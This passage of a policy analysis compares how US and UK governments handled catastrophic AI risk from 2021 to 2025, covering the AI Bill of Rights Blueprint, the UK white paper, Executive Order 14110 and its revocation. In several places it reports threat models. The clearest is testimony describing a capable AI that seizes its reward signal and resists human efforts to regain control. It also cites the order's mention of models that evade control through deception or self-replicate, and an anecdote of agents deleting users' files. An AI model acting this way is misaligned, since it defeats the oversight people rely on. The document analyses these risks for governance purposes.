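| Standard for transparency about government algorithms | Published; first pilots complete |
| Horizon scanning on AI safety, within six months | Not mentioned |
| Assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | Not mentioned |
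| Work on preventing catastrophic risks | Not mentioned |

The action plan mentions neither AGI nor catastrophic risk. Officials may still have studied these risks internally, and security agencies publish little of their work. But secrecy only partly explains the omission, because the UK Government used the same document to report on the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the internal AI ethics policies of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. It could have added a sentence saying that work on catastrophic risk had begun.

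The plan for the following year also did not mention long-term safety. Ministers intended to write the white paper, develop technical standards and promote the British approach abroad. They also reported that they had launched the review of Britain's computing needs. The white paper's idea of reporting large training runs later came from the debate around that review rather than from the actions ministers had set aside for long-term safety.

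In the strategy, ministers had named the risk of unaligned AGI and told officials to assess it, but ten months later they had reported no new institution and proposed no duty on developers. The white paper's short reference to existential risk, in Box 3.2, repeated part of what they had already promised in 2021.

### The months before the white paper

Two Oxford researchers, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023, nine weeks before ministers published the white paper. The committee was holding an inquiry into how Britain should govern AI. Cohen told the MPs that AI more capable than people posed a different class of risk, because "it could kill everyone".

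He explained the danger by comparing AI to a dog trained with treats. The dog learns to do whatever gets it a treat, which is usually what its owner wants. But if it finds the cupboard where the treats are, it can help itself and no longer has a reason to obey. A very capable AI that had learned to seek a reward signal might similarly take control of the signal. It might then use all the resources it could get to stop people from taking control back, leaving them too little to live on.

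The comparison illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that it will happen. It assumes that training produces a system that seeks the reward itself, and that the system becomes capable enough to overpower people trying to stop it. Researchers disagreed about both assumptions. Osborne said AI companies and countries were in an arms race, but he took some hope from the international control of nuclear weapons. He thought governments might agree on similar arrangements for advanced AI if they came to see it as a comparable danger.

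Before the white paper was published, a select committee had heard that AI could cause human extinction, but the hearing doesn't show that ministers agreed. Select committees examine the government's work and don't make its policy. By convention, ministers reply to a committee's reports, but they don't have to reply to every witness.

The Integrated Review Refresh of 13 March 2023, the security policy update that announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, treated AI as a technology in which the UK needed to be strong. It proposed no measures against engineered pathogens or the theft of a frontier model, though a security review was a natural place to discuss both.

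Two days later, the government published Sir Patrick Vallance's review of how to regulate digital technologies. The Chancellor had asked him how regulation could help new industries grow. For AI, Vallance recommended a clear policy on how copyright applied to generative AI and a "sandbox" in which companies could test new products under several regulators' supervision. These were sensible answers to the Chancellor's question, but they had little to do with catastrophic risk, which the question did not cover.

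### Knowledge and responsibility

The Blueprint and the white paper therefore reveal little about what the two governments knew about catastrophic risk, though they are good evidence of what the governments thought general AI policy was for. By late 2022, officials in Washington could read about superintelligence in the 2016 assessment, engineered pathogens in the commission's report and automated nuclear launches in the Pentagon's review. The Blueprint, which the White House addressed to everyone who designed or used automated systems, covered none of these dangers.

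In the United States, each danger was handled by the department that already dealt with something similar. The Pentagon was responsible for nuclear command, the Commerce Department for exports, and the Department of Homeland Security for disasters. This works well for dangers that resemble old ones, but a general-purpose model built by a private company was not a weapon under military command, an export or an emergency. None of these departments was clearly responsible for deciding how the developer should test it. NIST's sentence about stopping work applied to the developer, but NIST is not a regulator and could not enforce it.

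In Britain, responsibility was less scattered. The strategy gave the Office for AI, a small government unit, the job of coordinating the assessment of long-term risks. The same office published the 2022 policy paper ten months later, so its officials must have known about the subject. Yet the paper's only guidance on it for the regulators whom ministers expected to apply the framework was to concentrate on real risks, not hypothetical ones.

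Regulators and companies look to a government's main policy document to learn what it expects of them. A London laboratory that read the strategy in 2021 would have learned that ministers took unaligned AGI seriously, but not what they wanted the laboratory to do about it. The 2022 policy paper and the white paper would not have told it either.

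## Was the omission a mistake or a choice?

In Washington, the omission mostly followed from the Blueprint's purpose. The OSTP built it around harms people had already suffered and rights they already had, so a possible AI catastrophe fell outside its focus. Later accounts by the people who wrote it explain this focus but do not describe a decision to reject catastrophic risk. The choice was more explicit in London, where ministers named existential risk and decided to monitor it instead of legislating. Both governments had good reasons, but they left a gap. Preventing some of the worst dangers requires someone to act before a developer releases a model, and neither government gave anyone the power to do so.

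### The two arguments

People who defend the governments' priorities make four claims:

- Governments should deal first with documented harms to identifiable people.
- Testing, independent evaluation and the option not to deploy a system protect people from large harms as well as small ones.
- Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and suits the AI companies.
- Laws written too early do damage of their own.

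They conclude that a general AI policy did not need separate measures against catastrophic risk.

People who see a gap make three claims:

- Some harms are irreversible, so governments have to act before deployment.
- These harms come from what a model can do, not from any one use of it.
- No existing regulator is responsible for them.

They conclude that rules about uses, left to existing regulators, will miss these harms.

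A reader can accept most of both lists, since hiring discrimination can be urgent and an engineered pandemic would be irreversible. The main disagreement is over whether ordinary testing is enough and whether it is safe to wait.

### Starting from documented harms

When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy presented the Blueprint at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022, it described the problems it was addressing as "well documented". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint, gave a similar account in 2023 on Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic*. He said that the team wanted to centre people's protections and "didn't care about a particular piece of tech". On launch day he had similarly told his university that the aim was to protect Americans and make technology serve the country's values, according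 to Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022).

Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, another of the Blueprint's authors, had worked together for years on measuring discrimination by algorithms. Curtis (2023) reported in *Colby Debates a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that when Friedler visited Colby College to discuss the Blueprint, one stop was a class on AI and inequality. Other authors might well have chosen different examples for the Blueprint.

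The way the OSTP gathered its material also favoured present harms. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2025), a podcast conversation with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green, Alondra Nelson recalled that everyone on the team kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked. Their visitors included company staff, academics, rabbis and high school students. Nelson said that the Blueprint distilled what they heard and contained nothing that people in AI policy had not said before. Such conversations are a good way to learn about harms people have already experienced, such as losing a flat to a screening program, but they cannot provide first-hand accounts of harms that have not happened, such as a pandemic that began with a chatbot.

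The Blueprint also left out AI's effects on the environment, another large subject that does not fit easily into a list of individual rights. This suggests that the OSTP left out catastrophic risk because it had chosen to write about individual rights, rather than because it had singled the risk out as implausible.

Later evidence has supported the concern about everyday harms. In 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #9*, a podcast episode from April 2026, Nelson said that facial recognition had misidentified more than half a dozen people in the Detroit area and that employers' software was rejecting job applicants before anyone had read their applications. She also described a chatbot that New York City had bought to guide small businesses through its regulations, which told them how to break the law, for example by skimming workers' tips. In Britain, Responsible AI UK's *Human Rights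 and the Regulation of AI*, evidence to a parliamentary committee, urged caution about using AI to assess the ages of young asylum seekers, where an error could lead officials to treat a child as an adult.

These harms did deserve attention, but it does not follow that the documents should have left out the others. Janet Haven, who leads the research institute Data & Society, argued in a statement to the US Senate that policymakers had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people but no equivalent evidence of an existential threat from AI. She wanted Congress to concentrate on harms that Americans were already suffering. But even with nuclear weapons, physicists calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere before they tested the first bomb in 1945.

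A stronger reason to put present harms first is that governments have limited time and staff. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argued for dealing with more urgent harms first, especially as researchers had fewer resources. This reasoning applies to a legislature that can pass only one AI bill in a session, but much less to a 73-page advisory document, which could have included a page on dangerous capabilities without doing less for tenants or patients.

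### Rights that people already had

Calling the document a bill of rights narrowed it further. Nelson told Stening (2023), in *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype*, that employment law, civil rights law and what privacy law there was still applied when someone used AI, and that the name did not mean Americans needed a new set of rights. She made the same argument three years later on 99% Invisible, saying that a new technology does not require a new social contract.

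That works for hiring discrimination, which the law already forbade, but less well for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because in 2022 no American law specifically required the developer to check for that risk.

A bill of rights could have covered such dangers. *The right to protection from catastrophic AI risk*, a blog post responding to Lander and Nelson's 2021 article, noted that none of their suggested rights dealt with catastrophic or existential risk. It proposed "the right to a long-term future of human flourishing". Under this right, leading safety researchers and regulators would have to understand the alignment problem, describe what an aligned system looked like and specify ways to shut one down before anyone used a transformative AI system commercially. Developers would then have to build to that description and submit to outside audits.

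This was too demanding for a White House policy paper. The post conceded that researchers might never solve alignment, in which case the right would forbid transformative AI. It also doubted that the government's buying power, one of Lander and Nelson's ideas for enforcement, would influence developers who stood to make enormous fortunes. But the OSTP could have included a much more modest version in its existing principle on safe systems, advising developers of very capable models to test for dangerous abilities and withhold any model they could not make safe.

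### Is ordinary testing enough?

Venkatasubramanian complained on Emerson Collective's podcast that companies had released some systems with no testing, and so experimented on the public. He said the Blueprint's technical companion was a way to teach developers which questions to ask and which tests to run. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further, arguing that a rogue AI would have to overcome many physical limits, and that researchers can reduce the danger at several points by working on pressing, tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority.

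This argument has some merit. A laboratory that tests honestly, lets outsiders examine its systems and gives a senior person the authority to stop a release is better prepared for almost any danger. Those habits take time to develop, and a company can develop them while working on a hiring tool.

But testers mostly find what they look for. On 99% Invisible, Nelson proposed that companies at least test for the ways people have misused earlier technologies, such as fraud and sexual abuse, because these problems appear almost every time. This is a sensible minimum that would have caught the apps that generate fake nude images of schoolchildren. It would not reveal an ability that no earlier technology had. To find one, such as a chatbot's ability to explain virology to a novice, the developer has to think of the danger first.

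*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why the most capable models are especially hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, misuse is difficult to prevent after a model's release, and it is difficult to stop the model's capabilities spreading. The Blueprint's safeguards are vulnerable to all three. A test before release may miss an ability nobody expected, monitoring may detect misuse only after the damage is done, and withdrawing a model achieves little once other people have copies.

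The Blueprint also left developers to test their own systems and decide what to do with the results. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* called this too ambitious for companies that generally profit from AI's opacity. The objection is more serious for catastrophic risks, because a company that ignores a small chance of disaster will usually face no consequences.

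### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* argued that such warnings had strategic value for people with investments in AI because they create urgency, predict a disaster that nobody can yet disprove, and draw attention away from laws that would cost companies money now. Altman had recently suggested that European regulation might force OpenAI to leave the EU.

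Nelson was sceptical for a related reason. She told Stening that when very accomplished scientists said they could not control their own inventions, she wanted to push them to use the same brilliance to build a better future. In the 2025 conversation with Green, she blamed public distrust partly on companies that released a product and then announced that it might kill everyone.

The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but motives are weak evidence about the size of the risk. A tobacco company might have had commercial reasons to warn about a rival's asbestos filters, but the asbestos would still have been dangerous. Some of the claims are also falsifiable. Researchers can't run an experiment on human extinction, but they can test whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work or tries to get around its restrictions.

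Companies can also benefit when governments do little. In February 2024, when the British approach already went further than the white paper, ministers told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported it (Parallel Parliament, 2024). If these companies' support for a warning is a reason to doubt it, their support for light regulation is a reason to doubt that too.

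The dates weaken this defence too, because the argument that extinction was a distraction became prominent in 2023 and is therefore poor evidence of why the OSTP wrote what it did in 2022. There was also little sign of such distraction in either document. Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, warned in its response to the white paper that ministers should not overlook near-term harms by focusing too much on "remote and extreme risks", although ministers had given existential risk only half a sentence.

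*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, makes a better case for different priorities. They argue that a negligent, reckless or malicious person with AI will probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might eventually do, and much earlier, so governments should worry about the person first. This is persuasive, but it does not vindicate the Blueprint or the white paper, because a malicious person with a very capable model is one of the dangers they handled worst.

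### The case for waiting

British ministers relied more on the argument that acting too soon would do harm than on doubts about extinction. They had called specific rules for foundation models "premature" and saw delay in adopting AI as harmful in itself. In her foreword to the government's response to the consultation, Michelle Donelan called rapid improvements in AI a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to improve public services.

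Later work partly supports ministers on technical grounds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a model's characteristics a poor target for regulation. Developers increasingly combine several models with other software, a practice known as scaffolding. A system's abilities depend on that software and on the computing power used to run it, as well as on training. A threshold for training compute may therefore miss a dangerous system built from smaller models, and a regulator would struggle to keep its criteria up to date. If Parliament had written a detailed compute rule in March 2023, it would probably have needed to revise it within a few years.

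But waiting is safe only if mistakes can be reversed. Suppose Parliament had required developers to report large training runs, which cost them £5 million a year, and repealed the rule after three years because it was useless. The country would have wasted £15 million. Now suppose Parliament had waited three years, and in that time a developer published a model that could help to start a pandemic. No later law could recall the copies. The first mistake is much more likely but far less harmful, so a government can reasonably accept a high chance of it to avoid a small chance of the second.

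This reasoning justifies cheap measures that a government can reverse, especially those that help it learn more about the risk. The white paper's tentative idea of reporting large training runs was such a measure. The same reasoning does not justify every precaution. A ban on large models would have cost far more than £15 million and might also have led to deaths.

### What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told ministers

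The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind the fuller proposal for reporting training runs, had warned the government before the white paper came out. The warning came in Jess Whittlestone's *Response to "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"*, a reply to the 2022 policy paper. She agreed that regulating AI by context had many advantages, but wrote that some important harms would inevitably fall outside existing regulators' remits. Her example was AI in dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A search for new drugs, for instance, could also find poisons.

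Whittlestone also thought keeping up with AI progress would be one of the biggest challenges. She asked ministers to pay for a central system to monitor that progress and the inputs that drive it, and to consider what foundation models meant for a context-based approach. She wanted somebody to have a clear mandate and enough capacity, but did not insist on a single new regulator.

Ministers followed some of this advice. The white paper's central functions included monitoring and looking for gaps, and the paper had a section on foundation models. Ministers cannot have overlooked the problem, so the British omission was a decision not to give anyone powers over it yet.

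The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made the critics' case most fully in *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its response to the white paper consultation run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It sorted AI risks by the stage at which they arise. The last column of the table adds who could have acted under the white paper.

| Stage | The think tank's concern | Who could have acted |
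|---|---|---|
| Development | A model gains dangerous capabilities and may adopt goals its user did not specify | The central risk team, which could only advise |
| Proliferation | Malicious people misuse a widely available model with no protections | No regulator with a clear remit over the developer |
| Deployment | Careless use in a high-stakes setting causes a catastrophic accident or damages critical infrastructure | The regulator for that sector, if it had enough power |
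| Wider effects on society | Lost jobs, international tension and weaker democracy | Several regulators and departments, each for part of the problem |

The claim that catastrophic harms come from capabilities and not uses is too broad, because some come from one particular use. If a company put an unreliable AI system in charge of a power station, the energy and safety regulators would be the right bodies to stop it, and the white paper's approach could have worked. The claim holds for the first two rows, where the danger exists before anyone has chosen a use, or where the user is a criminal whom no regulator supervises.

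The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended setting technical standards for everyone who developed, deployed or used foundation models, and preparing to regulate frontier AI. Leading laboratories would share capability test results and information about their computing power with the government, at first voluntarily. The Centre also endorsed the central risk function and wanted it to follow the "three lines of defence" model common in banking, in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team oversees them, and independent auditors check both.

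The think tank wrote after the white paper, when it had seen several more months of rapid progress, and it said that even its own earlier warnings had underestimated the pace. Its 2023 evidence is therefore a fairer guide to what ministers needed to do next than to what they should have known in March. Ministers had less excuse for neglecting Whittlestone's 2022 response, though they did not entirely ignore it.

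### What researchers made of the British approach

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation by the research organisation GovAI, helps to explain how ministers could know about a risk and still leave it out of their rules. It traces British concern about catastrophic AI risk back to around 2012, when progress at companies such as DeepMind began to cause alarm. Discussion of regulation at the time was about bias and discrimination. Both discussions continued for a decade, but the use-based framework of 2022 grew out of the one about bias and discrimination.

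Roberts and colleagues had doubts about coordinating so many regulators. Those doubts apply to ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones, so people can share them without believing in superintelligence.

In 2023 the US Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for views on national AI priorities. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information* argued that foundation models were already causing significant harm, and that the next generation, trained with far more computing power, was likely enough to be dangerous that it warranted regulation. The second claim was a forecast, and a sceptic at the time could reasonably have asked for evidence.

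In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. Neither company had proof that its model could do this, and neither reported an attack. But both concluded from their own tests that the danger was plausible enough to act on before release, as critics had said would become necessary.

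There were also small failures of control. Nelson mentioned on 99% Invisible that people had described AI agents wiping a hard drive or deleting all their emails. She did not think these agents had formed a plan, and losing an inbox is far from a catastrophe. But such accidents show that a system can do damage its user never wanted without being conscious or superintelligent.

### Can one framework serve both concerns?

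Nelson's own views suggest that it can, up to a point. In May 2023 she told Stening that AI posed a "spectrum of risks", that superintelligence was still an open question, and that she was not very convinced by arguments that people could not control the technology. She has since developed an idea she calls thick alignment, which means asking early and repeatedly how people will use a system, whose values it reflects and what could go wrong. Thin alignment means that a system meets a technical target. A facial recognition program that is 98% accurate might count as aligned in this thin sense, even as police arrest the wrong people because of it.

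Nelson and Green discussed a precedent from genetics, the Human Genome Project, which paid for research into its ethical, legal and social implications. Nelson credits years of such discussion with the speed at which scientists around the world condemned a Chinese researcher who had edited the genes of human embryos. She would like something similar for AI, but she acknowledged that the discussion had not stopped him. Rapid condemnation is valuable when a rogue scientist has harmed a few people and others might copy him, but it would be little use after the release of an engineered virus.

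By April 2026, Nelson was discussing measures that could prevent harm. Asked on 99% Invisible about AI that escaped control or developed a biological weapon, she said she did not care whether people called it AGI but had significant concerns about "advanced AI". She said someone needed the power to decide whether a company could release such a system, to switch it off, or to limit how long it ran and how much data it could access. She could see a need for federal law here. The Blueprint had left the decision not to deploy to the developer. Nelson did not say that the Blueprint should have gone further, but her answer is much closer to the critics' position than the Blueprint was.

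Some tools, most obviously independent evaluation, serve both concerns. In *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), Nelson said that she and about 30 others had just published a paper on how outsiders could find and report flaws in general-purpose AI. The same reporting system could handle a chatbot that gives racist advice about tenants and one that gives dangerous help with pathogens. AlgorithmWatch mainly investigates present harms but also takes long-term risks seriously. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) rejects AGI as the sole focus of policy and argues that highly capable models already need urgent governance.

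Other tools don't transfer so easily. A rejected job applicant can be helped after the decision, with an explanation, an appeal and perhaps compensation, but a pandemic has to be prevented. Equality lawyers can judge whether a hiring tool is fair, but a government needs biologists and security specialists to judge whether a model is dangerous, and it may want them to keep some of their findings secret. A framework that relied on public reports and individual complaints would fail to guard against dangerous models, and one that covered only the few largest developers wouldn't help the people misidentified in Detroit.

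A workable framework would therefore need separate duties for AI users and for developers of the most capable models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience took roughly this view in February 2024, when it welcomed more money for existing regulators but repeated that a purely sector-specific approach would not deal with highly capable general-purpose systems.

The two concerns overlap most in cases like the chatbots that have allegedly encouraged young people to harm themselves. The victims are identifiable and the harm is happening now, so it belongs with the problems the Blueprint addresses. But the product is a general-purpose model, people use it for companionship and therapy whether or not its developer intended that, and often no sector regulator is involved. Requiring the developer to test the model before release would help the affected families, and the same requirement could include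 tests for biological dangers.

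## How quickly did Washington move beyond the Blueprint, and did it last?

On 30 October 2023, 391 days after the Blueprint, President Biden ordered the developers of the most capable models to report to the federal government. That duty had lasted less than a year when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The institute that tested frontier models continued under a new name, states copied the order's compute threshold into law, and by late 2026 the Trump administration was collecting its own safety promises from the same companies. Less of the Blueprint's rights agenda lasted. Biden had kept it when he added frontier risk, but the Trump administration removed much of it from federal policy.

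### The count in days

| Date | Event | Step | Days after the Blueprint | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | The White House meets the heads of four AI companies | Statement | 212 | 155 |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments | Statement | 290 | 233 |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Duty ordered | 391 | 334 |
| 1 November 2023 | Vice President Harris announces the US AI Safety Institute | Institution announced | 393 | 336 |
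| 29 January 2024 | The White House reports that developers now have to file reports | Duty in force | 482 | 425 |
| 9 March 2024 | Biden signs a budget with money for the institute | Institution funded | 522 | 465 |

The first row, from May 2023, is the weakest evidence that Washington was moving beyond the Blueprint. Kamala Harris told the heads of Google's parent company, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that they were responsible for making their products safe before release, but the White House did not name any catastrophe it wanted them to prevent. It also announced a public test of several companies' chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference, partly to see how well the chatbots met the Blueprint's principles. Officials were still applying the Blueprint to the technology that would soon make it look incomplete. The first clear statement about frontier dangers came in July.

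The institution is also harder to date than the table suggests. Harris announced it in London on the first day of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. It had no director until February 2024, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it a month later. The duty came before the institution if the institution is dated from when it first had its own funding.

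Biden could move this quickly because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. His successor could cancel it just as easily.

### The promises of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. They were also to cover bias and discrimination. The companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and insider threats, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments.

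These promises dealt with two problems that the Blueprint had handled badly. The companies agreed to test for dangerous abilities instead of comparing a model with human performance, and to guard the model itself.

The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so they covered no existing product. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, but a promise to do "testing" is vague enough to make such a case difficult. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September.

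### What Executive Order 14110 required of developers

The order's reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

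That was a large change for a government whose main AI document a year earlier had not mentioned language models. The third example is loss of control, which none of the three earlier British and American documents discussed.

Biden told the Commerce Department to start collecting information within 90 days. Any company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the government about:

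- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company kept them secure
- the results of its safety tests, known as red-teaming, and what it had done about any problems

Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication. It did not itself require any testing, so a company that had run none of these tests had nothing to report.

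The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies about the industries that defence depends on. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, a trivial sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, or face the more serious penalty of up to a year in prison.

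Critics complained that Biden was stretching an emergency law to cover ordinary commercial research. The complaint has some merit, because Congress gave officials the power to demand information so that they could find out, for example, whether the country could make enough of an aircraft part. It had never debated a standing duty to report on AI. But the order did connect the reports to defence, since an adversary could steal a model's weights or use the model as a weapon. No court settled the question before the order was revoked.

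The order would have helped with some of the cases the Blueprint handled badly. If a company's tests had shown that its chatbot could guide a novice through making a virus, the government would have learned about it. If a laboratory had been about to connect a research model to the internet, officials would probably have known that the model existed and how the laboratory was securing it. After a theft, they would at least have known who was supposed to have the weights. But the reporting rules would not have let officials stop the company in any of these cases. A company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day.

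Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for this in January 2024 but did not finish it before he left office.

### Just above the line and just below it

Nobody can tell before training exactly what a model will be able to do, so the order used compute as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. British ministers had raised the idea of a reporting duty in March 2023 without suggesting a figure.

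A language model needs roughly six operations for each parameter and each token in its training data, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose that a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

This is just over the line, so the company has to report its plans, its security and its test results. A competitor trains a model of the same size on 16 trillion tokens:

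6 × 10^12 × (1.6 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The second company doesn't have to report anything. Its model was trained on about 6% less text, and users probably wouldn't notice the difference. If one of the models could help someone make a pathogen, the other almost certainly could too.

Any numerical limit treats some nearly identical cases differently, but the more serious problem with a compute threshold is that the relationship between compute and ability changes. As training methods improve, a company can build an equally capable model with less compute, so the threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. The order allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly. That was better than having no threshold, but it depended on the department's willingness to make the updates.

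Biological models needed their own threshold. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion units of genetic sequence takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. That is far too few for a frontier language model, but a specialised model of this size might be much better at designing proteins or viruses than a chatbot a hundred times larger.

Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters in a single data centre with very fast connections between machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, by then the standard training chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 chips. At its maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. At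 a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about a month. Officials could therefore learn where someone could train a reportable model, even if nobody had yet announced a plan to do so.

Both thresholds were high for 2023. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4's training compute was about a fifth of the general threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. The high thresholds answer much of the objection that such rules burden small companies. They also meant that few models, if any, can have crossed them during the short time the order was in force.

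### What the order took from the Blueprint

The frontier provisions got most of the attention but took up a small part of a very long order. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector.

Much of the rest of the order continued the Blueprint's work. In the section on equity and civil rights, Biden named the Blueprint first among the steps his administration would build on, and he mentioned hiring, housing and healthcare, three of the Blueprint's main subjects. He told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law against algorithmic discrimination and to report on AI in criminal justice. He also asked for guidance on public benefits, federal contractors' hiring software and tenant screening. The housing department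 had promised the tenant-screening guidance on the day the Blueprint came out, and published it in spring 2024.

The closest link to the Blueprint was in Biden's instructions to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. He told it to require minimum safeguards "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's framework. OMB did so in memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, 541 days after the Blueprint was published.

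The memo covered two kinds of AI use by agencies. A use was rights-impacting if the system's output was a main basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, privacy, or access to things like housing, credit or government benefits. A use was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Software that helps decide whether a veteran gets disability payments would be rights-impacting, and software that controls a dam would be safety-impacting.

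For both kinds, an agency had to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation and keep monitoring the results. For rights-impacting uses, it also had to look for and reduce discrimination, consult the people affected, tell them if AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out. These requirements are recognisably the Blueprint's five principles. An agency that could not comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

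The memo was the Blueprint's greatest practical success because it bound federal agencies, whereas the OSTP had been unable to make anyone follow its advice. But private landlords and employers could ignore the memo, and it did not cover national security systems. Its "safety-impacting" category also still depended on how AI was used. A federal hospital that relied on a chatbot for diagnosis would have to test it for that purpose, but the memo did not address whether the chatbot's developer had let it learn to make weapons.

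The Biden administration added frontier risk to its work on the Blueprint's concerns, and expanded both programmes in 2023 and 2024. The OSTP, which had published the Blueprint, worked on both. In April 2024 it published a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice a customer trying to assemble a dangerous virus.

Only the frontier provisions created new legal duties for private AI developers, while the rights provisions mostly directed agencies to issue guidance or enforce existing laws. A civil rights advocate could reasonably have been disappointed by that. But discrimination was already illegal, whereas the frontier provisions covered an area where developers had no such duty.

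### Revocation

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The first complaint was mainly about the order's reporting rules and the second about equity.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, where it was one item in a long list, according to a note to the US Code reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The order had been in force for 448 days, and the reporting duty for under a year. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule by the time of the revocation. The Blueprint did not need to be repealed because it had never been binding, and it was moved to the archive of the Biden White House's website.

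Three days later Trump ordered his advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). After that, the two strands had different outcomes.

On the rights side, the OMB replaced its memo on 3 April 2025, about four months after agencies had to start following the old safeguards. The new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept several safeguards, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a chance to appeal. It dropped the specific duties to look for discrimination, to notify people after an adverse decision and to offer an opt-out. A veteran could still appeal if an algorithm had helped to reject their claim, but might not be told that an algorithm was involved.

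Later that month Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Blueprint's idea of algorithmic discrimination depended heavily on effects. For example, nobody had to intend to discriminate for the healthcare algorithm to underestimate Black patients' needs. An agency that looks only for intent will miss most cases like this.

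Some policies from the Blueprint period were harder to remove. In 2022 the health department proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions, and it finalized the rule in 2024. The rule is based on the Affordable Care Act, so revoking an executive order did not affect it.

Frontier AI policy lost its only duty but kept its institution. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that week. The work changed less than the removal of "safety" from the name suggests. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before and after release, and had then tested models from both companies with its British counterpart. The renamed centre was to continue making voluntary agreements and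 testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

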